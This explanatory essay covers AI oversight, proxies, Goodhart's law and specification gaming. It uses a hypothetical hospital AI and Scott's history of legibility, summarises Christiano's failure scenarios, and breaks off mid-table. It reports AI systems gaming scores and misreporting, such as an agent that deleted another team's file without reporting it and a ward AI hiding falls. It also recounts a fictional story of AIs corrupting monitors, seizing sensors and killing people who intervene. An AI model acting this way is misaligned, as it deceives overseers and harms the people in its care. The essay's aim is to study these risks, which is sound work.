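# AI oversight and the risk of reshaping the world to make it measurable

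## What legibility, oversight and gaming a score mean

People who run AI systems judge them largely by results that they can check, score and compare, because nobody can watch everything a busy system does. Scoring creates pressure to raise the score, and sometimes the easiest way to do that is to simplify the system's surroundings without improving what the score was meant to measure. People disagree about whether AI systems, and the organisations that run them, will reshape parts of the world in this way, and their arguments draw on the history of states and managed workplaces as much as on computer science.

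Suppose a hospital puts an AI system in charge of a ward of thirty patients. The AI sets the rosters, writes the care plans, decides who gets help on the way to the bathroom and files the incident reports. The hospital cannot judge all of this work, so it scores the AI only on how many patients fall each week.

### Oversight and proxies

Oversight means the tests, scores, audits, monitoring and approvals that people or other AI systems use to judge an AI system's work. An automatic test compares a result with a fixed criterion, and the weekly fall count on the ward is one such test. Human raters grade work by reading or watching it, as a senior nurse might grade the care plans. When there is too much for people to read, developers increasingly have a second AI model grade it, and on the ward that model could go through every patient's notes overnight. Auditors later examine a sample of the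 work or the logs.

All of these rely on proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for the things people care about. The hospital wants patients to recover well, but recovery is slow to show and hard to measure. Falls are easy to count, and a badly run ward usually has more of them. Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, warns that organisations are tempted to choose whatever is easiest to measure, which is rarely what is important. In one of his examples, a manager counts a programmer's lines of code because judging how well the code performs takes more work.

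### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

An economist and a psychologist each put the trouble with proxies into words in the mid-1970s, independently of one another.

The economist Charles Goodhart was writing about British monetary policy in *Problems of monetary management* (1975). Goodhart's law holds that an observed regularity in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the regularity can be genuine and still depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected. Manheim gives the example of a classroom where students who sit at the front tend to get better grades. If the teacher moves the weakest students to the front, the pattern will probably vanish. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in a glossary of open scholarship, traces the better-known wording, "when a measure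 becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on audit in British universities.

*Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), by the psychologist Donald Campbell, states what is known as Campbell's law. The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the likelier it becomes "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Using the indicator this way can therefore damage both the number and the process it was meant to track. Campbell illustrated both with police clearance rates, the share of reported crimes that a force solves. Officers could make the rate misleadingly high by not recording complaints. The rate could also rise at the expense of the courts' work, because a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter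 sentence by confessing to a string of unsolved burglaries. The researcher Campbell relied on believed that many of these confessions were false.

So Goodhart's law concerns an inference that stops holding, while Campbell's concerns people who respond to being measured. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, bring the two together. They define a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation makes the statistical link between a goal and its proxy collapse, and they sort such effects by mechanism:

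- **Regressional.** If a ward's score is its true quality plus luck, a hospital that rewards the best scorer out of fifty wards is partly rewarding luck. No imperfect measure escapes this.
- **Extremal.** The link may hold only in the ordinary range. Among typical wards, fewer falls go with better care, but a ward with no falls all year may be one where nobody gets up.
- **Causal.** The overseer acts on the measure and breaks the link in doing so, as the teacher did with the seats.
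- **Adversarial.** Someone else, with different goals from the overseer's, breaks it.

### Specification gaming

AI researchers call the same problem specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define it in *Specification gaming* (2020) as behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the outcome its designers intended. The classic example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Researchers used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error on a numerical reward, to train a system to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The game gave points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the boat circled endlessly in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats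 and never finished, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players. OpenAI concluded more generally that designers often fall back on "imperfect but easily measured proxies".

Definitions of gaming a score vary. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) uses a near-synonym, "reward hacking", only for cases where pursuing the proxy makes the system do worse at the true objective. Under this definition, a system that raised its score and changed nothing else would not be reward hacking.

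Current systems still do this, at very different rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, includes a test of how often AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) cheat on ordinary work. The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the December 2026 results, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. This wide spread suggests that gaming is not a fixed property of capable AI. In one run, an agent told to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The deletion did free the space, so a check on free space alone would have passed the run. Gray Swan's rate combines such shortcuts with outright tampering with the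 scorer, so it gives little idea of how often agents alter their surroundings.

### Four ways to halve the falls

That difference, between interfering with a score and changing what the score measures, is easiest to see with some arithmetic. The number of falls on the ward's record is a product of three things:

recorded falls = hours patients spend on their feet × falls per hour × share of falls recorded

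Suppose the patients spend a combined 400 hours a week on their feet, someone falls once in every 50 of those hours, and staff record every fall. That makes eight recorded falls a week. The AI can halve that number in at least four ways.

| What the AI does | Hours on feet | Falls that happen | Falls on record | What gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 400 | 8 | 8 | – |
| Better care | 400 | 4 | 4 | Nothing |
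| False reporting | 400 | 8 | 4 | The record |
| Neglect | 400 | 4 | 4 | Care that nobody scores |
| Reshaping | 200 | 4 | 4 | The patients' strength |

Better care might mean non-slip footwear, a review of the drugs that make patients dizzy, and a nurse to support patients when they need help walking. Patients walk as much as before but fall half as often.

False reporting changes the record or the sensor but not the thing being measured. Here the AI files half the falls under another heading. Krakovna and colleagues describe a real case from a robotics experiment, in which a simulated hand was supposed to grasp an object and human evaluators judged it through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp it.

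Neglect means moving effort away from what is not measured. The AI takes nurses off wound dressings and has them escort patients down the corridor instead. Falls really do decrease, but other care gets worse. Manheim gives the example of a school whose score is half reading and half arithmetic, so science, art and physical education don't count towards it.

Reshaping changes the people, places or work being measured so that a good score is easier to get, without improving what the score stands for. The hospital AI does this by keeping patients in bed, and clinicians have raised the same worry about fall targets in real hospitals. Manheim and Garrabrant call this mechanism the "cobra effect", after a possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. In their model, an agent rewarded on some measure finds a cause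 of that measure that was constant or unobserved when the overseer chose the measure, and changes it. When the hospital chose to count falls, patients walked about 400 hours a week and nobody thought of that as a variable, so the count tracked the quality of care. The count stops tracking the quality of care once the AI can change how much patients walk.

All of this can happen without any intent to deceive, because the system adjusts to its score and the score improved when patients stayed in bed.

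Bed rest isn't always reshaping either. It is the right treatment for some patients on some days, and if the hospital cared only about falls, halving them this way would be a success. Whether it counts as reshaping depends on what the score was supposed to stand for, and people can disagree about that. Krakovna and colleagues raise the same difficulty with an imagined system that directs traffic. It could earn a high reward by pleasing its users with good directions or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach, and the researchers see no clear distinction between the two.

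### Why reshaping is the hardest to detect

Suppose an inspector visits the ward. If the AI has filed false reports, the inspector can check the falls record against X-ray requests or the patients' own accounts. If the AI has neglected unscored care, the falls record is accurate, but an inspector who looks beyond the score can find old dressings and infections and hold the ward to an existing standard.

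When the AI reshapes care to improve the score, the inspector checks the record and finds it accurate. The score has improved by as much as the AI reported. Staff who let these patients rest are following the care plans, because the AI wrote the plans that way. To object, the inspector needs to know how many hours patients spend on their feet, which the hospital never asked for, and needs a view of how many hours they should.

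This gets harder over time, because patients who lie in bed lose strength. If the weakened patients fall once in every 25 hours of walking, a manager who restores the old 400 hours will see sixteen falls a week, twice the original number. Anyone looking at the score would then conclude that the bed rule had been keeping people safe.

Even so, a daughter who visits her father and finds that he no longer gets up can tell without any data that something is wrong, though she may not be able to do much about it.

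### Two senses of legibility

Besides lowering the count, bed rest makes the ward easier to monitor, because all thirty patients are in numbered beds instead of spread between the corridor, the day room and the garden. This is an increase in legibility of the world, which is how easily an outsider can identify, count and compare what is in a place or an organisation. This use of the term comes from the political scientist James C. Scott, who wrote about states that remade forests and villages so that officials could count them.

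Writers on AI more often use "legibility" to mean how easily people can follow what an AI did and why, for instance through readable logs or stated reasons for its decisions. Either kind of legibility can exist without the other. An AI might explain every decision in plain English on a ward that no outsider could make sense of, or an AI whose workings nobody understands might run the ward with the numbered beds.

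Neither sense of legibility implies that anything is going well. Elizabeth, who writes the blog Aceso Under Glass, borrowed Scott's word for how easily a reader can check a claim, and treats that as separate from whether the claim is right. A legible claim can be plainly wrong, but someone can then point out where. In the same post, Elizabeth concedes the usual complaint about legibility in Scott's sense, that pushing for it "cuts out illegible sources of value".

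Demands for either kind of legibility can change the world in the same way. A hospital that insists on a ward it can monitor from an office may keep its patients in bed. It may do the same if it insists on an AI whose decisions any reviewer can follow, because a rule such as "Nobody over 75 walks unaided" is much easier to explain and defend than a judgement about one man's balance on one afternoon.

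### Three positions

Some people warn that AI systems trained and managed by scores will remake their surroundings to suit the scoring as they take on more of the world's work, perhaps irreversibly. Sceptics reply that bad measures are an old problem which people notice and correct, and that an AI able to read messy detail has less use for a tidy world than human officials had. Others argue nearly the opposite of the warning, that too much of the world is hard to check and people should deliberately make parts of it easier to check so that they can rely on AI there.

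Much of this depends on factual questions, such as how badly targets damage the work that nobody measures, and whether anyone notices in time. Another is whether learning systems change people and places to score better, or mostly exploit flaws in their tests. The sceptics' case also depends on the claim that an AI which can read every nurse's note gains little from a simpler ward. For all three camps, it matters whether adding hours on feet to the hospital's score ends the trouble or moves the pressure to whatever the new score leaves out.

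## How states remade forests and villages to be counted

The idea that overseers remake what they measure owes most to *Seeing Like a State* (1998), in which James C. Scott developed his sense of legibility. Scott wanted to know why so many large government schemes to improve people's lives had failed in the twentieth century. He began with earlier states, where officials in the capital had only a rough idea of how many people lived in a province, what they owned or how much they harvested. Units of length and volume differed from town to town, and local elites preserved these differences because they made it easier to resist the capital. Officials could therefore provoke a revolt by setting a tax too high or lose revenue by setting it too low.

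In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, Scott describes how states replaced local arrangements with ones that a stranger could use, such as permanent surnames. Until at least the fourteenth century, most Europeans had only a given name, with a trade, nickname or father's name added if someone needed to tell two Johns apart. When Florence tried to list its inhabitants and their wealth in 1427, a third of households in the city gave a second name, compared with a tenth in the countryside, where officials seldom came. Land registers similarly tied each plot to someone who owed tax on it.

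A French tax shows how a measure like this can change the thing it measures, even when no official wants it to. In the 1790s the government began to tax houses by their windows and doors, because an assessor could count those while walking round the building, and bigger houses usually had more of them. Peasants responded by building and renovating with as few openings as they could, which made their houses darker and stuffier but no smaller. The government could make up the lost revenue by charging more per opening, but Scott thinks the health of the rural population suffered for more than a century.

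### The German forest

In Scott's best-known case, officials did the reshaping themselves. The rulers of eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony drew income from their forests, and their officials wanted to know how much wood they could sell each year without running out. That question left out most of what was in a forest. Villagers fed animals on the leaves, gathered nuts, cut fence posts and made medicines from bark and roots, but none of this brought the crown much money.

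To answer the question, foresters marked out a representative plot and sorted its trees into five size classes. For each class they defined a standard tree, the *Normalbaum*, and estimated its timber by treating the trunk as a cone:

volume = ⅓ × π × (radius at the base)² × height

A trunk 30 metres tall and 40 centimetres across at the base comes to about 1.26 cubic metres. The foresters then counted the trees in each class, multiplied each count by the volume of the standard tree, and added up the results. They could use assumed growth rates to draw up tables of future yields and decide how much to fell each year.

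Up to this point, the method described the existing forest. If the real trees matched the standard ones badly, a forester could measure more plots or add another class. Scott emphasises the next step, in which foresters changed the forest to fit their figures. They began to clear the mixed woods and replant them with Norway spruce or Scots pine, all of one age, in straight rows. In a stand of 400 spruces of the same age, a forester can measure one tree, multiply its volume by 400 and get about 500 cubic metres, with little error.

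Uniform forests had advantages besides being easier to count. Work crews could manage them by following a few simple rules, and timber merchants could buy logs that were all alike. Conifers also grow fast and straight, so a forester who didn't care about yield tables might have planted them too. Scott's account doesn't separate these motives, so it is hard to say how much of the replanting was done to make forests easier to measure.

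The new forests did well for nearly a century, with steady yields at low cost. Problems were slow to appear partly because spruce takes about 80 to 100 years to reach felling age, and the first crop grew in soil that the old woods had built up. Foresters had cleared away the underbrush and dead wood, and so lost many of the insects, birds and mammals that helped to renew the soil. Pests and diseases also spread easily among trees of the same species and age, and storms could flatten whole stands. Later crops grew worse, and foresters had to spend heavily on fertiliser and pesticides and try to bring the missing animals back.

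Scott calls the long-run results catastrophic. In his book, he quotes a German forester's estimate that production fell by 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations of pure spruce. That decline is serious, but the forests kept producing timber.

The plantations only partly fit the definition of reshaping. The treasury's only aim was timber revenue, and the plantations provided it for several decades. Villagers lost their fodder and firewood immediately, while the treasury suffered only later, when the soil deteriorated. The yield tables had treated the soil as a constant, much as the hospital had treated the hours its patients spent on their feet.

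### Tanzania's planned villages

Moving people was much more destructive than replanting trees. Between 1973 and 1976, President Julius Nyerere's government in Tanzania moved about five million people, farmers and their families, into new villages. The economist Brad DeLong gives this figure in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (1999), a review of Scott's book.

Many people would share Nyerere's reasons for gathering people into villages. Most rural Tanzanians lived on scattered homesteads close to their land, and he argued that the country could never bring schools, hospitals, clean water or electricity to each one. Villages would let farmers share tractors. They also made people easier to tax and instruct. Nyerere thought it might sometimes be necessary to make every farmer in an area grow a set acreage of a crop until they saw that it gave them a more secure living.

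Officials put many of the villages beside all-weather roads, where the land was often unfamiliar or unsuitable for the crops people knew. Some families ended up on poor soils on high ground. Farmers now lived too far from their fields to watch over the crops or deal with pests in time. Herders had to bring their cattle to a single place, which ruined the grazing around it. Crowding encouraged cholera and outbreaks of livestock disease. Tanzania had to import large amounts of grain in the middle of the decade, though drought in the same years makes it hard to say how much of the shortfall came from the moves.

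Scott writes that the harm was limited because the Tanzanian state was too weak to enforce everything it ordered, and because peasants ran away, smuggled, traded unofficially and dragged their feet.

### Local practical knowledge and the four conditions

The planners in Tanzania lacked knowledge of particular places, such as which slope holds water in a dry year or how close to a field someone has to sleep to keep animals out. Scott calls this local practical knowledge *metis*, a Greek word for the cunning of Odysseus. People acquire it by doing the work, and much of it is hard to write down as rules. Scott argues more broadly that every formal system depends on it. In a work-to-rule strike, for instance, employees do only what the rulebook requires, and production slows or stops because the rules don't describe how the work gets done.

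Planners who ignore this knowledge make mistakes, but most of these mistakes stay small. Scott argues that a full-scale disaster requires four conditions at once. The first is administrative simplification, which all modern states practise. The second is what he calls a high-modernist ideology, officials' confidence that science and planning can redesign a whole way of life. This confidence leaves them little reason to consult the people living it. Third, the state must be willing and able to impose the plan by force. Fourth, civil society must be too weak to resist, often because war, revolution or colonial rule has broken the organisations through which people would normally object. *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010), a blog essay on the book, sums up the combination as arrogance about knowledge plus authoritarian power.

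The conditions explain why a surname or a land register rarely ruins anyone, and why the same way of thinking did so much damage in Tanzania. They also make the theory hard to test. Scott chose his cases because they had failed, so these cases can't show how often simplification goes wrong. DeLong asks why the book opens with German foresters rather than English farmers of a century or so earlier, who had worked out by systematic experiment which crop rotations and nutrients would keep land productive.

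### What historians and economists dispute

Forest historians have questioned several parts of the German story. Grewe (2011), in *Woodlands*, describes the earlier woods as intensively farmed for centuries, with a variety that came from that use, whereas Scott describes an old-growth forest. If Grewe is right, the plantations destroyed a working landscape more than a wilderness, which makes the villagers' loss more important to the story. Grewe also finds that rural people resisted the new regime, and that foresters often could not enforce it until industrialisation had begun.

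The uniform forest spread largely by imitation, not on the orders of a single German state. Hölzl and Oosthoek, in *State Forestry in Northern Europe*, point out that German forests came under central administration only in the Nazi period and in communist East Germany. Before that, many governments adopted similar methods. The ideas also came partly from abroad. *Der 'deutsche Wald' als Produkt eines transnationalen Wissenstransfers*, an article on the German forest as a product of international exchange, points to French works on forestry that appeared in German in the 1760s.

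Historians also dispute whether the foresters were solving a real problem. Schenk (2006), in *Wood shortage in the 18th century*, recounts how the economic historian Joachim Radkau read the official complaints of wood shortage around 1800 as a tool for restricting and disciplining the rulers' subjects. Forest historians replied that the shortages were real and came before state forest management. Kuester (2013), in *Contemporary research in forest history in Germany*, thinks it quite possible that some regions, or even the whole country, ran short. Officials may have used scarcity as a pretext for control, as Radkau's reading implies, or their counting of the trees may have met a need that villagers had too.

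Some evidence suggests that state forestry helped restore forest cover. Hölzl and Oosthoek describe a pattern across northern Europe in which forest cover shrank, then grew again after modern forestry arrived. Industrialisation often came at about the same time, so it may explain part of the recovery. But Britain industrialised first, and both its formal state forestry and its forest recovery came late, which suggests that policy mattered. Forest cover is a simple measure, though, that counts an acre of spruce in rows the same as an acre of mixed oak and beech.

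By the 1880s some foresters in Germany were themselves warning that single-species stands encouraged disease and exhausted the soil, and a movement for "biological" forest management was calling for mixed woods and methods suited to each site. The Swedish forest scientist Henrik Hesselman took up the movement's ideas in the 1920s to raise timber yields, so scientific forestry didn't have to mean uniform forestry. German foresters adopted mixed stands on some scale between the wars. But despite the earlier warnings, Swedish forestry turned strongly towards single-species stands after 1945, when machines and fertiliser had changed what was practical.

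The economist DeLong agrees with almost everything Scott writes about central planning, but objects that Friedrich Hayek had made the same argument decades earlier. Hayek held that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among millions of people and that no central board could collect it. He concluded that decisions should be left to the people on the spot, who can use what they know, and that markets make this possible.

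Scott resists that conclusion. He argues in his essay that large companies standardise the world just as states do, except that "for capitalists, simplification must pay". DeLong calls the claim "at best undemonstrated". He sees local practical knowledge all over modern business, such as the flick of the wrist that gets a barcode to scan and the skills that airline pilots spend hours practising in simulators. He argues that companies that try to design jobs that don't need such skill usually fail, and then lose business to companies that value it.

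The history of German farming partly supports Scott here. *The Magic of One* (Uekoetter, 2011) traces how single-crop farming became dominant there despite serious doubts among farmers, advisers and scientists. The decisive changes came after 1945, with large-scale animal production, maize and new ways of handling liquid manure. No one forced farmers to adopt them. DeLong would probably answer that customers wanted cheap food, as he does about the hard, tasteless tomatoes that growers developed for machine picking. But food prices don't reflect the condition of the soil, so customers' choices don't show whether the change was good.

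Whether a scheme counts as a failure can depend on who is judging it. Levy (2010), in a letter to Cato Unbound, notes that Scott's planners remake society so that they can know it, and that they often succeed in learning much of what they need for their own purposes. Soviet collective farms are an example. Scott thinks they failed badly at producing food efficiently, and he takes seriously estimates of around ten million deaths from collectivisation. But they did let the government decide what people planted, take a large share of the grain and break the countryside politically, so an official who looked only at grain deliveries could have reported a success.

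### What people gain when a state can see them

Scott never claims that people would be better off if states knew nothing about them. He gives the example of a road between Durham and Guilford, Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, which suits both towns. But several other towns nearby also have a Durham Road. If someone is bleeding after a crash, the ambulance driver needs to know which road they are on, and the state's name, Route 77, makes that clear.

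Public health depends on the same sort of standard record. In his book, Scott credits the US Centers for Disease Control, which gathers reports from a network of hospitals, with spotting Legionnaires' disease and AIDS as new illnesses. Scott sees legibility as making a state more capable, for good or ill. In his essay, he observes that a government needs it both to pay benefits to people with a particular disability and to keep watch on its political enemies.

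In *Promiscuous, Productive Ideas* (2010), his reply to Scott, the economist Donald Boudreaux argues that standard names and measures also help commerce, because they let far more people coordinate their plans and let strangers trade and specialise. He agrees with Scott that useful local knowledge is lost in the process.

DeLong's reply, *Perhaps. And Sometimes* (2010), is about people whom the state cannot see well enough to protect. In 542 the emperor Justinian complained that great landlords were hiring away his soldiers to work on their estates, as what DeLong calls bully-boys. One such landlord was Flavius Apion. A letter survives from his tenant Anoup, whose cattle had died and who owed 15 gold coins. Anoup was legally free but called himself a slave and begged for mercy. The emperor's ignorance of life on the estate did not help Anoup, but better information might not have helped him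 either, because Flavius Apion had at one time headed Justinian's administration. DeLong concedes that states have not been very good at restraining their own officials, whether or not they can see their people.

In a 2017 article on state capacity, the political scientists Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang looked for a broader pattern than one old letter can show, using the ages that people give in censuses. Where the state knows little about its people, many of them report a round number, so the census shows too many people aged exactly 30, 40 or 50. Lee and Zhang found that states with more accurate ages tended to be better at collecting tax and providing public goods. This doesn't prove that better records caused the better services, since a capable government may simply be good at both. It is still evidence against the idea that legibility usually leaves people worse off.

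### What carries over to other overseers

Any organisation that deals with many people at a distance has to rely on a simplified picture of them. Rinehart (2024), in *James C. Scott, Legibility, and the Omnipresence of Tech*, applies this idea to Facebook, which sorted its users into categories for advertisers. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 13 percent of users said the categories described them very accurately and 46 percent said somewhat accurately. Another 27 percent felt misrepresented, and 11 percent had no category. So even a company with a huge amount of data described many people inaccurately, though the survey doesn't show whether AI that can read detail would do the same.

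Facebook could mislabel people but couldn't move them, so its errors did not lead to anything like Tanzania's forced resettlement. Its opponents could also fight back. A civil rights group sued over the use of Facebook's advertising tools to exclude people from housing adverts, and the US Department of Justice eventually joined in. In 2022 Facebook's parent company agreed to change its advertising system and dropped thousands of categories. In Scott's terms, civil society was strong enough to force a correction. In Tanzania, Nyerere's government could send soldiers and officials into the countryside, and no court would stop it.

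State power mattered most when officials wanted to override people who objected, but much of the change happened without that kind of coercion. French peasants closed up windows in their own houses because they were taxed on the number they had, and German farmers turned to single crops after the war although many had doubts. An employer or a hospital can attach rewards to a count just as easily as a treasury can. The harm then depends a good deal on whether the people affected can leave or complain, and on whether anyone with the power to change the measure hears them.

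## The warning: AI judged by scores may remake what is scored

Scott's planners had to work through people, who could drag their feet or run away. The warning about AI concerns overseers who hand the work to machines and judge it by scores. As an argument, it has five premises:

1. Overseers can reward only what they can check.
2. Training and competition select for whatever scores well.
3. Changing the surroundings is often a cheaper way to score well than doing the task better.
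4. Capable AI systems have wide power to change their surroundings.
5. When a system does this, its overseers see a record that is true and improving, so nothing prompts them to step in.

If all five hold, AI systems will reshape much of what people put them in charge of, and their overseers will count the results as successes. The argument holds even if no AI lies or wants power. A hospital chain could try a hundred slightly different ward AIs, keep the one whose patients fell least often, and end up with one that favours bed rest, although nobody planned it.

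### How much of the argument is empirical

Almost by definition, overseers can reward only what they can check, since a score has to come from something a person or an instrument recorded. How much of what matters goes unrecorded is an empirical question, and the answer varies. A hospital, for example, could check far more than patient falls if it were willing to pay for it.

Even a score that tracked quality well in the past can be a bad thing to maximise. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways that AI could cause a global catastrophe, shows formally that a proxy can correlate with what people value in past data without the policy that has the highest expected proxy score also having the highest expected value. Suppose that 20 of 30 patients recover well in hospital wards with eight falls a week, and 24 of 30 in wards with four. Fewer falls then go with better recovery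 in the hospital's data. No ward in the data kept every patient in bed. Doing so might cut falls to one a week but leave only 12 patients recovering well, and an AI that minimises falls would still choose it.

Training more or less has to select for high scores, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour came before a reward. Competition is less certain to do so, since hospitals might choose between AI suppliers by comparing fall counts or by asking the nurses.

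The warning depends most on the claim that changing the surroundings often takes less work than doing the job better, and that claim is entirely empirical. Suppose that halving patients' falls through better care takes 60 extra nurse-hours a week, spent walking with patients and reviewing their drugs. Keeping patients in bed also halves the falls, and it frees nurses for other work. An AI with a fixed staff would score better by choosing bed rest. In some other jobs, an AI can't raise its score by changing the surroundings. For example, an AI that looks for fractures in X-rays can't change how visibly bones break, so unless it cheats on its test, it has to get better at reading X-rays.

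An AI system's power over its surroundings depends on what people let it do. Nyerere's government needed soldiers and officials to move farmers, but the ward AI only has to edit the care plans, because the hospital has told its staff to follow them. If nurses could ignore the plans, the AI would have much less power to keep patients in bed.

Reshaping leaves the record accurate by definition, but overseers may still learn that something is wrong in other ways, such as through complaints from families or a comparison with a nearby hospital. Larger systems offer fewer of these checks. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could gradually lose influence to AI, points out that for many of society's large systems "we lack external reference points" to judge how well they are aligned. A regulator has no second economy to compare with the first, for example. The paper proposes tracking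 human influence with new measures, such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. These would show how much influence people had handed over, but not whether they were worse off for it.

### Christiano's easy and hard goals

Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on getting AI systems to do what people want, gave a much-cited version of the warning in *What failure looks like* (2019). The essay's second part is about AI systems that seek influence. Its first part describes a slower catastrophe, in which society gets more and more of what it can measure and gradually loses control of the rest. Christiano contrasts goals in pairs:

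| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them work out what is true |
| Making someone feel less uncertain | Increasing what they know |
| Raising reported life satisfaction | Helping people live good lives |
| Reducing reported crimes | Preventing crime |
| Increasing wealth on paper | Increasing real control over resources |

He explains the difference with a voter called Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is of little use for helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. The helper has to understand the question.

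People already find it easier to pursue the measurable goals. Christiano argues that machine learning will widen the gap, because it lets people try a huge number of strategies. Suppose one campaign message in a thousand exploits a quirk that wins votes without informing anybody. A campaign that tests ten messages has about a 1 percent chance of including one, while a campaign that tests ten thousand will find about ten. The extra testing helps much less with Bob's own question, because the test doesn't distinguish good advice from advice that pleases him.

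Christiano has since clarified that humans do the trial and error. An AI system may understand perfectly well what it is doing, but people chose it because it scored well. As measurable goals get easier to achieve, he expects the organisations that pursue them to do better than others and to control a growing share of resources. He doesn't assume that companies or states will compete harder than they do now.

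The essay applies this to four kinds of institution. Companies deliver value to consumers, as measured by profit, and eventually make most of that profit by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extorting and stealing. Investors own shares in these companies and try to use the profits to affect the world, but their advisers manipulate them into believing they have had an effect. Police forces reduce complaints and raise people's reported sense of security. In time they do so by hiding their own failures, suppressing complaints and coercing citizens. Legislators pass laws that seem to address real problems, and eventually the best way to keep up that appearance is to weaken people's ability to notice the problems.

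For a while, Christiano thinks, people will keep up by improving the proxies and banning particular kinds of abuse. Eventually that job also becomes too complicated for human reasoning, and people leave it to systems that were themselves developed by trial and error to meet some measurable goal. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they really do get richer for some time, and partly because the system is also optimising for the country to "appear to be prosperous".

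The essay is short, and its argument relies heavily on the word "eventually". Christiano gives reasons to expect a drift towards measurable goals, but he doesn't show how a company would go from pursuing those goals to extortion while courts and customers are still around.

### The 2021 story

In 2021, Christiano published a piece of fiction that filled in some of the missing steps, though he did not mean it as a forecast. Compared with what he expected, AI in the story is somewhat harder to align, society handles it more competently, and things still turn out worse. He guessed that the story was at about the 10th to 20th percentile on each count.

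The story begins with an economic boom. AI systems run factories, warehouses and shipping, and they design robots and military drones. At first this makes sense to people, but soon nobody can say why one factory design is better than another, because nobody knows exactly what the robots inside are doing. People therefore judge by results. Companies pay their shareholders, products sell, the balances in people's accounts go up, and American cities remain unharmed in elaborate war games.

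Some of these results turn out to be false. One person's AI financial adviser puts money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and reports an excellent quarter despite having no revenue. In one war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city as long as the drones can corrupt the messages coming out of it to make everything there look fine.

People find these problems easy to fix. If a fraud comes to light later, the adviser that fell for it gets a large penalty in training, and if someone corrects an audit, the corrected figure counts. The military checks satellite images instead of relying only on messages from the city. People audit the auditors and put up so many cameras that tampering with one achieves nothing. The AI systems learn to avoid anything that would look suspicious a year later.

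In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Christiano explained why such repairs could be misleading. He compared an AI to an employee who cares only about good performance reviews. The employee can do much useful work, and might also fool a manager who reviews each week separately. The manager can respond by reviewing a month at a time, and later several years. Each extension fixes every problem seen so far but leaves room for deceptions that take longer or are more elaborate than any before, and people find it hard to act on a danger with no precedent.

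A longer review would help even less with reshaping. The manager catches a fraud because the truth eventually comes out, but on a ward where patients stay in bed, the fall count is correct and could stay low for years.

In the story, the repaired monitoring works, but the world gets stranger. Automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories. Scientists give up on contributing and study machines that AI has designed. Chief executives can talk as if they understood their companies only because AI assistants supply the talking points. When drones start to steal, kidnap and extort, governments bring in rules that make attacks easier to trace, supported by more cameras, complicated bookkeeping and lists of everyone who could build a lethal drone. People don't understand how the rules work, but they can see that the attacks have stopped. By every measure they have, they are healthier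 and happier, but many are still frightened. They could still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant.

For a time, watchdogs can explain why a particular development is dangerous, and people act on their warnings. Later, nobody can tell real warnings from bogus ones. Some AI auditors always report that all is well, while others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in a way people can follow. An investigator who takes a factory apart finds huge numbers of components and can't tell what they are for.

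Finally the monitoring fails completely, and no report shows it. The machines break into the sensors, seize the data centres and replace the incoming data with readings that always look good. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. By then people can't reverse what has happened, a condition known as lock-in.

Christiano's story depends on several assumptions, which he lists. One is that AI systems keep trying to make things look good by human standards, though they might instead learn a quite different goal. He doubts that society would be as competent as it is in the story, and thinks a mess of open fraud and theft much earlier is also likely. He would find the story much less frightening if change came more slowly, mainly because people would have time to solve the problems.

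### A more complicated world with simple reports

Scott and Christiano describe very different worlds, though people often mention them together. In *Seeing Like a State*, Scott calls the premodern state "partially blind" and compares its later simplifications to "abridged maps". The foresters and planners he describes then changed the land until it looked more like the map. In Christiano's 2021 story, the world grows more complicated every month while the reports of rising profits and no attacks stay as simple as ever, and nobody changes the world to match them.

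Scott's pattern and Christiano's both start with an overseer who relies on a simplified picture, but they lead to different outcomes, so evidence of one wouldn't be evidence of the other. If AI oversight follows Scott's pattern, hospitals, farms and offices will become plainer, more alike and easier for a visitor to check. If it follows Christiano's, the visitor will understand less each year.

The drone rules are the part of the story closest to Scott's work. A complete inventory of people who could build a weapon is much like a land register, except that only machines can make sense of it. The world in the story has become more legible to AI systems and less legible to people.

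Which pattern is more likely may depend on how the overseer checks. If an inspector has to walk round a ward and understand it, having all thirty patients in numbered beds helps. But a simpler ward doesn't help an inspector who only reads the weekly total, and an AI that keeps that total low is free to make the ward more complicated.

### Reshaping, false reporting or both

Christiano doesn't separate reshaping from false reporting, and his examples include both.

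| Example | What the overseer sees | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
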